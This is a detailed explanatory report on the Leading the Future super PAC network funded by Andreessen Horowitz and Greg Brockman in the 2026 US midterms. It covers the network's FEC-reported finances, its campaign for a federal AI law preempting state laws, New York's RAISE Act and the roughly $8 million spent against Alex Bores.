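# The super PACs backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz in the 2026 US midterms: what they sought and what they got

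## The super PACs, their donors and the rules they work under

Leading the Future is a network of US political committees that worked to elect allies of the AI industry in the November 2026 midterms. About two thirds of its disclosed money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Nearly all the rest came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna. The network wanted Congress to pass a single national AI law that would override state AI laws, and it backed candidates in both parties who favored one. It also spent heavily to defeat Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who had written an AI safety law and was running for Congress.

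### The elections and the spending rules

Midterms take place halfway through a president's four-year term. The 2026 midterms filled all 435 House seats and about a third of the Senate, along with most governorships and thousands of state legislative seats. In most states, each party's voters first choose a nominee in a primary, held between March and September, and the nominees then compete in the general election, which in 2026 was on November 3.

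Many districts lean so far toward one party that its nominee is almost certain to win. In these safe seats, the primary decides who goes to Congress. Primary turnout is low and the candidates are often little known, so outside advertising can make up much of what voters hear about them. In competitive races, which independent raters think either party could win, the parties and their allies spend so heavily that a new group's money buys less attention.

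Federal law lets a person give a candidate no more than $3,500 per election in 2025–26 and bars corporations from giving to candidates. Donors can get around those limits by giving to super PACs. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government could not restrict what corporations spend on elections independently of candidates, and a federal appeals court soon removed the caps on gifts to groups that only spend independently. A super PAC may therefore take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them for or against a named candidate, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. This spending, mostly on ads, is called an independent expenditure. Super PACs must report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports.

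How independent the spending is remains disputed. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points to close connections between super PACs and the politicians they help. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger rules to keep the two apart. Both groups favor tighter limits on political money, but the gap they describe is well known to people who work on campaigns. A candidate can post video footage and preferred talking points on a public website, and a super PAC can use them without any contact between the two.

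The other vehicle is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. It may run ads on issues and even support candidates, as long as politics is not its main purpose. Such nonprofits are commonly called "dark money groups" because they do not have to tell the public who funds them. If one gives to a super PAC, the FEC report lists the nonprofit as the donor and does not show who funded it.

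### Leading the Future and its money

The network went public in late August 2025. Fortune (2025) described a $100 million operation that would help friendly Democrats and Republicans in national and state politics. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, stressed its other aim, defeating candidates who wanted stricter regulation. The launch announcement, reprinted by the business site Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), listed a16z, the Brockmans, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity as supporters. It said more than $100 million was "already committed", but only about half of that had arrived by the end of the year.

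Two consultants from opposite parties run the network. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm with many Republican clients. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and then chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats.

In practice, Leading the Future holds the money that other committees spend. The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which the AI policy publication Transformer compiles from FEC data, showed no independent expenditures by Leading the Future as of early June 2026. The ads came from two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. A separate committee, American Mission Florida, received $3 million for state politics in March 2026. Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who welcome data centers, joined late and began advertising in mid-October.

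Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, runs issue campaigns. The super PAC Leading the Future reported a single donation of $500,000 to it in 2025 (a sentence in a report by the Washington news site NOTUS could be read as saying $5 million). The two groups ran a $10 million campaign that year for a federal law overriding state AI laws, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. But apart from transfers to its two arms, Leading the Future reported spending only about $1 million in 2025. If the campaign cost anything near $10 million, most of the money came from donors whom no FEC filing identifies.

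In the table below, the figures for disclosed gifts to the lead committee come from Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 and its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the following quarter. The figures for the two small gifts to the arms come from NOTUS and from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker of the network's finances.

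| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | a16z (half attributed to Marc Andreessen, half to Ben Horowitz) | Leading the Future | $25,000,000 |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12,500,000 |
| October 21, 2025 | Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 |
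| By December 31, 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| February 11, 2026 | a16z (same attribution) | Leading the Future | $25,000,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$75,850,000** |

Andreessen Horowitz's management company made each of the firm's payments, and the filings attribute each one in equal halves to the two founders. "The firm gave $50 million" and "Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each" therefore describe the same money, and counting both would double the total.

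The figures below cover the lead committee alone, quarter by quarter. Those for the second quarter, which the committee reported in mid-July, come from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* and from a running total of nearly $76 million in Inc. (2026).

| Period ending | Received, with interest | Transferred to affiliated groups | Held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $50.3 million | $10.5 million | $39.3 million |
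| March 31, 2026 | $25.2 million | $13.0 million | $51.1 million |
| June 30, 2026 | under $0.5 million | $20.0 million | $31.5 million |

By the end of June 2026, the committee had taken in nearly $76 million, transferred $43.5 million to its arms and kept $31.5 million. The transfers become campaign spending only when an arm buys something with the money. As of December, Citation Needed's tracker showed $37.6 million in independent expenditures by the whole network across 50 races. Its $80.8 million fundraising total appears to count $5 million twice, because Think Big's receipts include a $5 million transfer from the lead committee.

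The filings also show that the Brockmans gave $25 million, all on one day in September 2025, though some accounts say $50 million. The higher figure includes a promised gift. Leading the Future had said that a second $25 million would follow in early 2026, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*. The first-quarter filing contains no such gift, and the second-quarter receipts are too small to include one. In June Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time", and Citation Needed still listed only the original $25 million in December. Some of the confusion may also come from a separate pair of gifts, also worth $25 million, that the couple made in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting President Trump. Gizmodo reported the gifts to both super PACs together.

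In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The federal filings account for a little over half of that. Money raised by state committees and Build American AI could explain part of the gap, and so could pledges. If pledges were counted, the total probably included the Brockmans' second $25 million.

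### The link to OpenAI

The FEC filings show no gift from OpenAI itself, although news reports often call the network "OpenAI-backed". The filings name the company as Brockman's employer, which a committee has to ask of any sizable individual donor. Campaign Legal Center nonetheless lists OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, among the companies and individuals that together gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups.

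In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, had told CNN in February that the company stayed out of PACs and 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its own political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*).

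The statement left out Lehane's own role. Transformer reported that he was among those who advised on setting up the network, and people in AI policy circles believe he chose Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted at the start and was not currently involved.

In May, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, told Transformer in text messages that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto and not with him. Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to the nonprofit. Leamer may have used "OpenAI"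 as shorthand for Brockman, which would fit the filings. The nonprofit does not publish its donors, so outsiders cannot check who funded it.

Many people at OpenAI disliked the connection. Employees pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a small super PAC that campaigns for stronger AI rules and workers' rights. Others who listed OpenAI as their employer had given about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, Inc. reported. Brockman told staff in his June message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction.

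The evidence supports the description "backed by OpenAI's president" rather than "backed by OpenAI". Lehane's advice at the founding means the company was less distant than its June statement implied, but the filings show no sign of corporate money from OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz made its payments as a firm, and they were twice as large as those from OpenAI's president.

### The crypto model and the other networks

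The plan came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections, most of it from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from a16z. Fairshake supported Democrats through one affiliate and Republicans through another, so that the industry would have allies whichever party won. It also targeted a few opponents to deter others. Early in 2024 it spent about $10 million on ads against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California, who lost her primary. That autumn it spent about $40 million in Ohio against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who lost his seat. Most of the ads did not mention crypto.

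It is hard to say whether Fairshake caused either defeat, since Porter faced a better-funded Democrat and Ohio voted for Trump by 11 points. Even without proof that it did, some politicians will avoid opposing the industry if they believe that doing so will bring ten million dollars of attack ads. A large unspent reserve after the election sustains that belief.

In February, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) connected the new network to that success. Leading the Future closely resembles Fairshake. It has the same division into party arms, a16z is a founding donor, and the strategist Vlasto has worked for both. By Citation Needed's count, half of Leading the Future's independent expenditures supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and 22 percent opposed a single person, Alex Bores. Like Fairshake, it also kept a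 reserve. Its October filings showed that it still held $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis in *The Intercept*.

The crypto industry had faced little organized opposition money in 2024. The AI industry was divided, and Leading the Future had an early rival in Public First, a network that favors stronger AI safeguards. At its center is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that former Democratic congressman Brad Carson helps lead. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in corporate money in February 2026; OpenAI had declined to give as a company. In April, Carson said the nonprofit held more than $50 million; Anthropic was the only donor it had disclosed. The network has three super PACs: Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy for Democratic races, and Defending Our Values for Republican ones. In the second quarter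 of 2026, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, while Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. At the end of June, the three super PACs together held about $2.1 million, compared with $31.5 million in Leading the Future's main account. This comparison overstates the imbalance because it excludes any money left in the nonprofit.

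Two other industry-funded efforts were active in the same elections. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and whom to oppose. Meta set up its own super PACs, which focused on state races.

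## What they asked for: one national AI law in place of state laws

By the summer of 2026, Leading the Future's leaders consistently said they wanted a "national framework", meaning a single federal law on AI. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto asked for a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". In April, Vlasto and Zac Moffatt had told Axios they judged candidates on "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework". The network backed supporters of a "responsible national framework" and opposed those who undermined it, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026).

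The network's launch announcement, as reprinted by Georgia CEO, did not call for a single national law. In it the founders promised "a clear, high-level policy agenda" for Washington and the states, and said they would fight policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI. But Moffatt and Vlasto did complain at the time about opponents who would "erect a patchwork of regulation", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. "Patchwork" is the industry's usual word for differing state laws.

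The network's agenda combines a federal AI law, an end to differing state rules, and the defeat of candidates who stand in the way. It openly supports the first two. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a report on three of its endorsements, the network said its main goal was to elect supporters of federal policy from both parties and so avoid a separate approach in each state. Vlasto denies that this makes the network an opponent of state laws. The founders announced the third aim in 2025, when they said their super PACs would support candidates who shared their agenda "and oppose those that do not". Later statements were milder. In July 2026 the network's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that its money would build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

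Critics believe the real aim is as little regulation as possible. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, wrote at the launch that the plan was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) repeated the line shortly before the election. Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress described the donors as people who say "don't regulate anything", according to Common Dreams.

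The endorsements fit that description only in part. The three Democrats Axios named, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, had all said AI needs regulation, for reasons that included privacy, jobs and the environment. CNBC also found that Leading the Future and its rival Public First both supported some safeguards, such as protections for children online. Whether the critics are right depends mostly on what the federal law would require of AI companies. In its statements, the network promises jobs, safety and victory over China but lists no duties for developers.

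### How a federal law can displace state laws

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can go further and bar states from regulating an entire subject. Supporters of preemption can therefore want very different things.

In a hypothetical case, a state requires AI developers to report any serious safety incident, such as the theft of a powerful model, to state officials within three days. A company that trains such models does business there, and Congress is considering its own law.

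Congress could set a minimum that states can exceed, usually called a floor. Suppose the federal law requires a company to report to a federal agency within fifteen days, and a state requires a report within three. The company has to file with the state by the third day and with the federal agency by the fifteenth. In states with no AI law, only the federal duty applies. Every American gets some protection, but the company still has to keep track of each state's rules.

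If Congress sets a ceiling, the federal law imposes the same fifteen-day reporting requirement but bars states from adding to it. The company files one report, and the state can no longer fine it for missing the three-day deadline. The effect on public safety depends on how strict the federal rule is, because states cannot make up for a weak one.

The third possibility is a pause, or moratorium. Congress bars states from enforcing their AI laws for, say, ten years and puts nothing in their place. The company no longer has to report the incident to anyone, unless a law on another subject, such as data breaches, covers it.

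Only a ceiling or a pause would end differing state rules. A floor would create a national law but not a single set of rules for companies, so Vlasto's request for a "consistent" framework makes most sense as a request for a ceiling. Even a ceiling could leave state laws on deepfakes or child safety untouched if it covered only incident reporting.

The parties in Congress disagreed along these lines. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's AI commission in the House, said there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing", but noted that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal floor on privacy. In November 2026 a sponsor of the leading House bill proposed to rewrite its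 ceiling as a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The attempts of 2025

Congress first tried to pause state AI laws in the spring of 2025, when Republicans led by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into President Trump's main budget bill. State attorneys general and privacy groups objected, and more than 260 state legislators called the ban "reckless" (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Cruz and other supporters of the ban joined the majority once they had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition. Leading the Future launched less than two months after the vote, and the defeat helps explain why its founders turned to elections.

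In November 2025, Scalise and other House leaders looked for a way to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill. Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal "a poison pill", and civil rights advocates pointed out that it had nothing to do with defense. This attempt also failed.

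Trump then acted on his own, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he used it to direct the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous". Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed the order. By the following June, the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

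The order also called for recommendations to Congress, which the White House published on March 20, 2026. It proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" and covered subjects such as children's safety, copyright and the effect of data centers on local communities. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, observed that the recommendations left other major issues untouched. By then the proposal was to replace state laws with a national standard, which was easier to defend than pausing them with no replacement, but how much the standard would require of AI companies was still undecided.

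### Build American AI's campaign

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, campaigned directly for the federal law. Its organizers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported. The campaign began in late November 2025, while House leaders were still trying to use the defense bill. Nathan Leamer, the group's executive director, said its purpose was to win "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. The group later urged Congress to adopt the White House recommendations.

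The ads that recruited supporters dealt with other subjects. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that they asked people to give their contact details to help the US AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home." By February 2026 the group claimed 500,000 supporters. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) noted that advocacy groups often present the size of their email lists as proof of grassroots support. People who sign up to protect American jobs may have no view on whether Congress should override their state's laws, so the number is weak evidence of support for preemption.

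The group also paid for messages that did not look like ads. In May 2026, Wired reported that it was paying influencers on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 per video to present Chinese AI as a national security threat. Staff at the marketing agency that ran the project said the goal was to "subtly shift public debate".

The subject changed again in August 2026, when Build American AI announced that it would spend millions of dollars defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It had about $50 million on hand at the time, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). That was more than Leading the Future's main account had held at the end of June. Local opposition to data centers had become a major issue in the midterms, and a federal framework would not necessarily settle it.

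### The denial and the RAISE Act

Vlasto told CNBC that the network was not against state laws and cited its support for New York's RAISE Act, which puts safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers. But CNBC reported that the network had spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the law's sponsor in the State Assembly, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version.

The two positions are compatible because the law changed before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and cut the penalties, bringing the law closer to one California had passed that autumn. Technology lobbyists had sought such changes, arguing that state laws should match, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul called the result "a unified benchmark". Leading the Future supported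 the final version and continued to oppose Bores.

Vlasto's denial is accurate up to a point. The network can accept a state law that closely follows an existing one, but it objects when a state goes further. A legislature that may only copy other states' laws has little real power over AI. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, takes a harder line than Vlasto did. It has spoken against state regulation and endorsed the White House plan, which calls on Congress to preempt state AI laws. A preemption law could displace the act Vlasto cited, depending on how Congress wrote it.

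The network's endorsements are consistent with its position on the RAISE Act. It will support candidates who favor regulation, as it did Hoyle, Menendez and Torres, provided that Congress does the regulating.

### What Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI proposed

Andreessen Horowitz has published a more detailed plan for federal law, and so has OpenAI.

In December 2025 Andreessen Horowitz set out nine principles in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Congress would make the rules for developing AI models, because models cross state lines. States would police harmful uses within their borders under their laws on fraud, discrimination, consumer protection and children's safety. Developers of the more powerful models would have to publish a list of facts, which the firm compared to a nutrition label, such as who built the model, when it came out, what it is for and which languages it supports.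 The firm also suggested that a federal office could test what models can do in areas such as biological weapons or evading human control.

Matt Perault, of a16z's policy staff, summed up the firm's approach as "regulating use, not development" in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*. He said that audits and impact assessments burden startups without much benefit, and argued that an impact assessment is unlikely to prevent a fraud, while the threat of punishment might. That argument is reasonable for fraud but weaker for a rare disaster, where punishment comes too late and the company may not be able to pay for the damage.

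OpenAI's plan goes further. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, written in July 2026 by the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most capable models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal office. Developers of these models would also have to undergo independent audits, report incidents, meet security standards and protect whistleblowers. Until Congress acts, Lehane wants large states to pass matching laws, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism".

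| Subject | Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who regulates model development | Congress | Congress, with matching state laws until it acts |
| What developers publish | Basic facts about each model | Safety plans, risk assessments and their results |
| Independent audits | Policy staff object to them | Mandatory for the most capable systems |
| Incident reporting | Absent from the plan | Mandatory |
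| What states keep | Harmful uses, insurance, education | Child protection, energy, environment, AI education |

In the invented example, OpenAI's plan would still require the AI company to report its incident, but Andreessen Horowitz's plan might not. A reporting duty on developers would probably count as regulation of development, so Congress would bar states from imposing one, and the firm proposes no federal duty to replace it. On that one subject, the plan comes close to what Lieu called "preempting with nothing". Both companies can say they favor a national framework, and so can a candidate who has not decided between their plans.

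This was a large change from OpenAI's earlier position. In March 2025 it had asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary partnership in return, according to Fortune (2025). By the spring of 2026, with Congress deadlocked, Lehane told Politico he was trying to get "a bunch of the big states to come together and mirror each other" (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*). Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken the California and New York laws, but that he was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed an Illinois bill requiring outside audits, a requirement that neither California nor New York had.

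By September OpenAI was asking California to toughen a law it had once fought. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) saw no contradiction between this and the gifts OpenAI's president made to a network that wanted to override state laws. On her reading, the company cares more about having a hand in writing the rules than about whether the states or Congress make them. That fits OpenAI's lobbying better than it fits the Brockmans' donations, which the couple made months before the strategy took shape.

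### The argument for one rulebook

Supporters of a single law say that differing state rules cost too much, crush small companies and help China, but these claims are not equally strong.

The first has an obvious basis, since a company that sells the same AI product across the country must study every state's rules and may have to write different reports or build different versions to satisfy them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025. But only 131 passed, about one in nine, and companies do not have to comply with the rest. State AI laws also cover matters as different as deepfakes and discrimination, so most companies would face only some of them.

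CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It does not measure what companies spend on complying with state laws. In an essay, Andreessen Horowitz has itself described an "evidence gap" that keeps courts from weighing the burdens of state AI rules.

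The state laws that most concern developers of advanced models were also becoming more alike. California, New York and Illinois adopted similar requirements, and Lehane himself wrote that such laws could create a national standard in practice. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the worry about a patchwork of state laws "bears little resemblance to reality".

Industry groups also disagreed about whether New York's RAISE Act made the patchwork of state laws better or worse. On the day Hochul signed it, Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York technology companies, welcomed it as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". The American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, complained in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that the law added to "a growing patchwork". Both have a point. The New York law resembles California's, which makes it cheaper to follow, but it is still a second law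 with its own regulator. Illinois's later law is similar to both but adds audits.

The claim about small companies is plausible in general. Unlike a large firm with a legal department, a startup must take engineers off its product to deal with a new rule. A patchwork of state laws may burden large platforms, but a16z said it could "cripple Little Tech", its name for startups. Yet the laws that Leading the Future fought hardest over mostly don't apply to startups. The RAISE Act applies to "the largest AI developers", according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The argument is stronger against broader laws that also cover companies that only use or adapt AI. CCIA warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment" when it asked Connecticut's governor to veto one broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

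Trump's warning that China would "easily catch us" without one federal standard is the hardest claim to test. Nobody has shown that a state AI law has held back an American developer in competition with China. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals kept releasing more powerful models after California and New York passed their laws in 2025. This is only weak evidence that the laws do no harm, because they are new and fairly light. A demanding law in a large state could slow a release, and similar laws in all fifty states might slow many releases.

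Lehane's argument about national security is better. Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks takes technical staff and access to classified information, which states do not have. That is a strong reason for Congress to fund federal testing, but a weaker reason to override state laws on disclosure or incident reporting, since Congress could set up the testing and leave those laws in place.

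### The states' reply and Public First's condition

State officials answer first that Congress has not acted. Hochul said that New York was stepping in "as the federal government lags behind". That was still true in late September 2026, the Senate's last week before the election. The only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a relatively toothless one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

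Politicians in both parties opposed preemption. Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative from South Carolina, wrote a letter against it that nearly 300 state lawmakers signed. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who was planning his own AI consumer protections, said, "We have a right to do this," The Daily Upside reported.

The second reply is that one state can try a rule, others can see how it works, and Congress can adopt what succeeds. The short history of AI safety laws supports this. California began with disclosure, New York adopted much the same approach, and Illinois added independent audits, which OpenAI now wants Congress to require nationwide. If the ten-year pause had passed in July 2025, Illinois could not have enforced its audit requirement.

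But a large state's law can shape what companies do everywhere, because they may find it easier to follow one strict rule than to treat each state separately. Andreessen Horowitz objects that a state's disclosure law can burden an out-of-state developer who never meant to sell there. The *Fortune* commentary partly concedes this point when it defends state laws as de facto national standards. Voters in other states had no say in California's law, even if they benefit from it.

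Public First has fought attempts to override state AI laws, but it accepts that Congress may eventually do so. Its leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington dealt with the problems of AI comprehensively. In July 2026, Public First's nonprofit began a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

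Carson therefore disagrees with many supporters of preemption about what should come first. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* asks Congress to override certain state laws temporarily while it develops a lasting national framework. Carson wants the federal safeguards in place before the states give anything up. His order has a practical advantage for people who want stronger rules, because state laws give companies a reason to seek a federal law, and a company that is already free of them has less reason to accept new duties from Congress.

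Even a federal law that imposes real duties may not satisfy that condition if it overrides too much state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act, a House proposal, to be the best federal plan so far for the safety of advanced AI. But he concluded that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override too many state laws.

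## New York's 12th District: the campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's opposition to strict state AI laws led it to campaign against Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had written the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. In 2026, Bores ran for the Manhattan US House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The 12th District is safely Democratic, so the party's June 23 primary would effectively decide the race. Bores, a former engineer at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, promised to regulate AI in Congress as he had in the state legislature.

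### The RAISE Act as passed and as amended

The legislature passed the act in June 2025. That version, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had trained at least one "frontier model" and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing. A smaller model also qualified if its developer had spent more than $5 million on computing to train it to a similar level using a frontier model, a technique called distillation. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

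Before releasing a frontier model, a company had to write a safety plan, publish it with sensitive details removed, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The plan had to address "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The company could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. This ban was the bill's strongest provision because it let the state go to court before a model had caused any harm.

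Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill put broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In December she sent lawmakers a copy with the text crossed out and replaced, almost word for word, with that of SB 53, a California law enacted that autumn, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

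Hochul treated her draft as a best offer, the sponsors would not accept it, and the talks stalled for a time. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes what the legislators then won back. Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but New York kept its 72-hour deadline. The sponsors also secured a new state office to oversee AI developers and tighter wording that requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk.

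Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would replace its text in the new year. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares the June 2025 bill with the replacement text published by the New York State Senate.

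| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue over $500 million |
| What they must publish | A safety plan | A safety plan, and a report with each new model |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
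| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Theft of a model | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amendment weakened the law most by removing the release ban and cutting the fines by 90%. The switch from a computing-cost threshold to a revenue threshold also matters, because an AI company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells much. Such a company must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but the main clause on fines applies only to developers above the revenue threshold.

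Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline but applied it to fewer events. The June text would probably have required a company to tell the state within three days if its most powerful model was stolen. The amended text requires the company to report the theft only after someone has been hurt.

The final law is stricter in other respects. Unlike the June bill, it requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have found in models they use internally. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The new office can also add reporting rules. Gounardes called the law the strongest of its kind in the country, and Bores said it proved that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

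CNBC reported that Leading the Future came to support the law, and the amended text helps explain why. A company that already complies with California's law has little new to write. The facts that every developer must publish about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, are close to the list Andreessen Horowitz proposed for federal law in the month Hochul signed. The state office may also let a company meet the incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal one. These terms were tolerable to a network that wanted matching rules now and a national law later.

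Bores had fought for the stricter bill and regarded California's law as "merely a first step". He wanted to continue that work in Congress, which would write the national law.

### From the announcement to the attack ads

The network named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the stricter bill. Its leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), which reprints a CNBC report. According to the privacy association IAPP, they also called the bill a "clear example of the patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" they opposed. Bores (2026) wrote in *The Nation* that a caller had warned him the day before, and that the network at first promised to spend "millions".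 Three weeks later it raised the figure to at least $10 million, but it ended up spending about $8 million.

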